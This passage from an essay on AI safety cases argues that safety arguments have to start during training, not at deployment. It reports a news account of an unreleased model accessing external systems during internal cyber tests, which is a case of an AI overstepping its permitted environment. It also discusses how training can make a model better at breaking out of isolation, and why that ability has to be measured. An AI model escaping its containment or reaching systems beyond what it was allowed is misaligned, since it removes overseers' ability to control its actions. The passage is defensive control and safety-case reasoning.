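For the most capable AI models, a safety case that starts at deployment may start too late, because a model's weights change throughout training and it already takes actions during reinforcement learning. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI tightened isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems in August after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber tests. It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards. eWeek also reported that OpenAI had admitted its safety rules were outdated and was rewriting them.

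In Diemert and Weber's terms, a safety case for training has to deal with type III changes, because nobody can list the weights that training may produce. Developers could avoid much of that difficulty by arguing that the model cannot affect anything outside its isolated environment, whatever its weights become. This type 0 argument would rest on evidence about the isolation.

However, training can also make a model better at finding weaknesses in that isolation. The heater's valve works whatever the gains are, but an environment that contained last month's model may not contain this month's. The evidence is therefore closer to type II, with a limit on the model's abilities as the extra condition. Testing the isolation against a model that could solve 30% of a set of break-out tasks would not cover a later version that could solve 60%. Developers would have to measure this ability regularly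 during training and stop before it exceeded the level they had tested.
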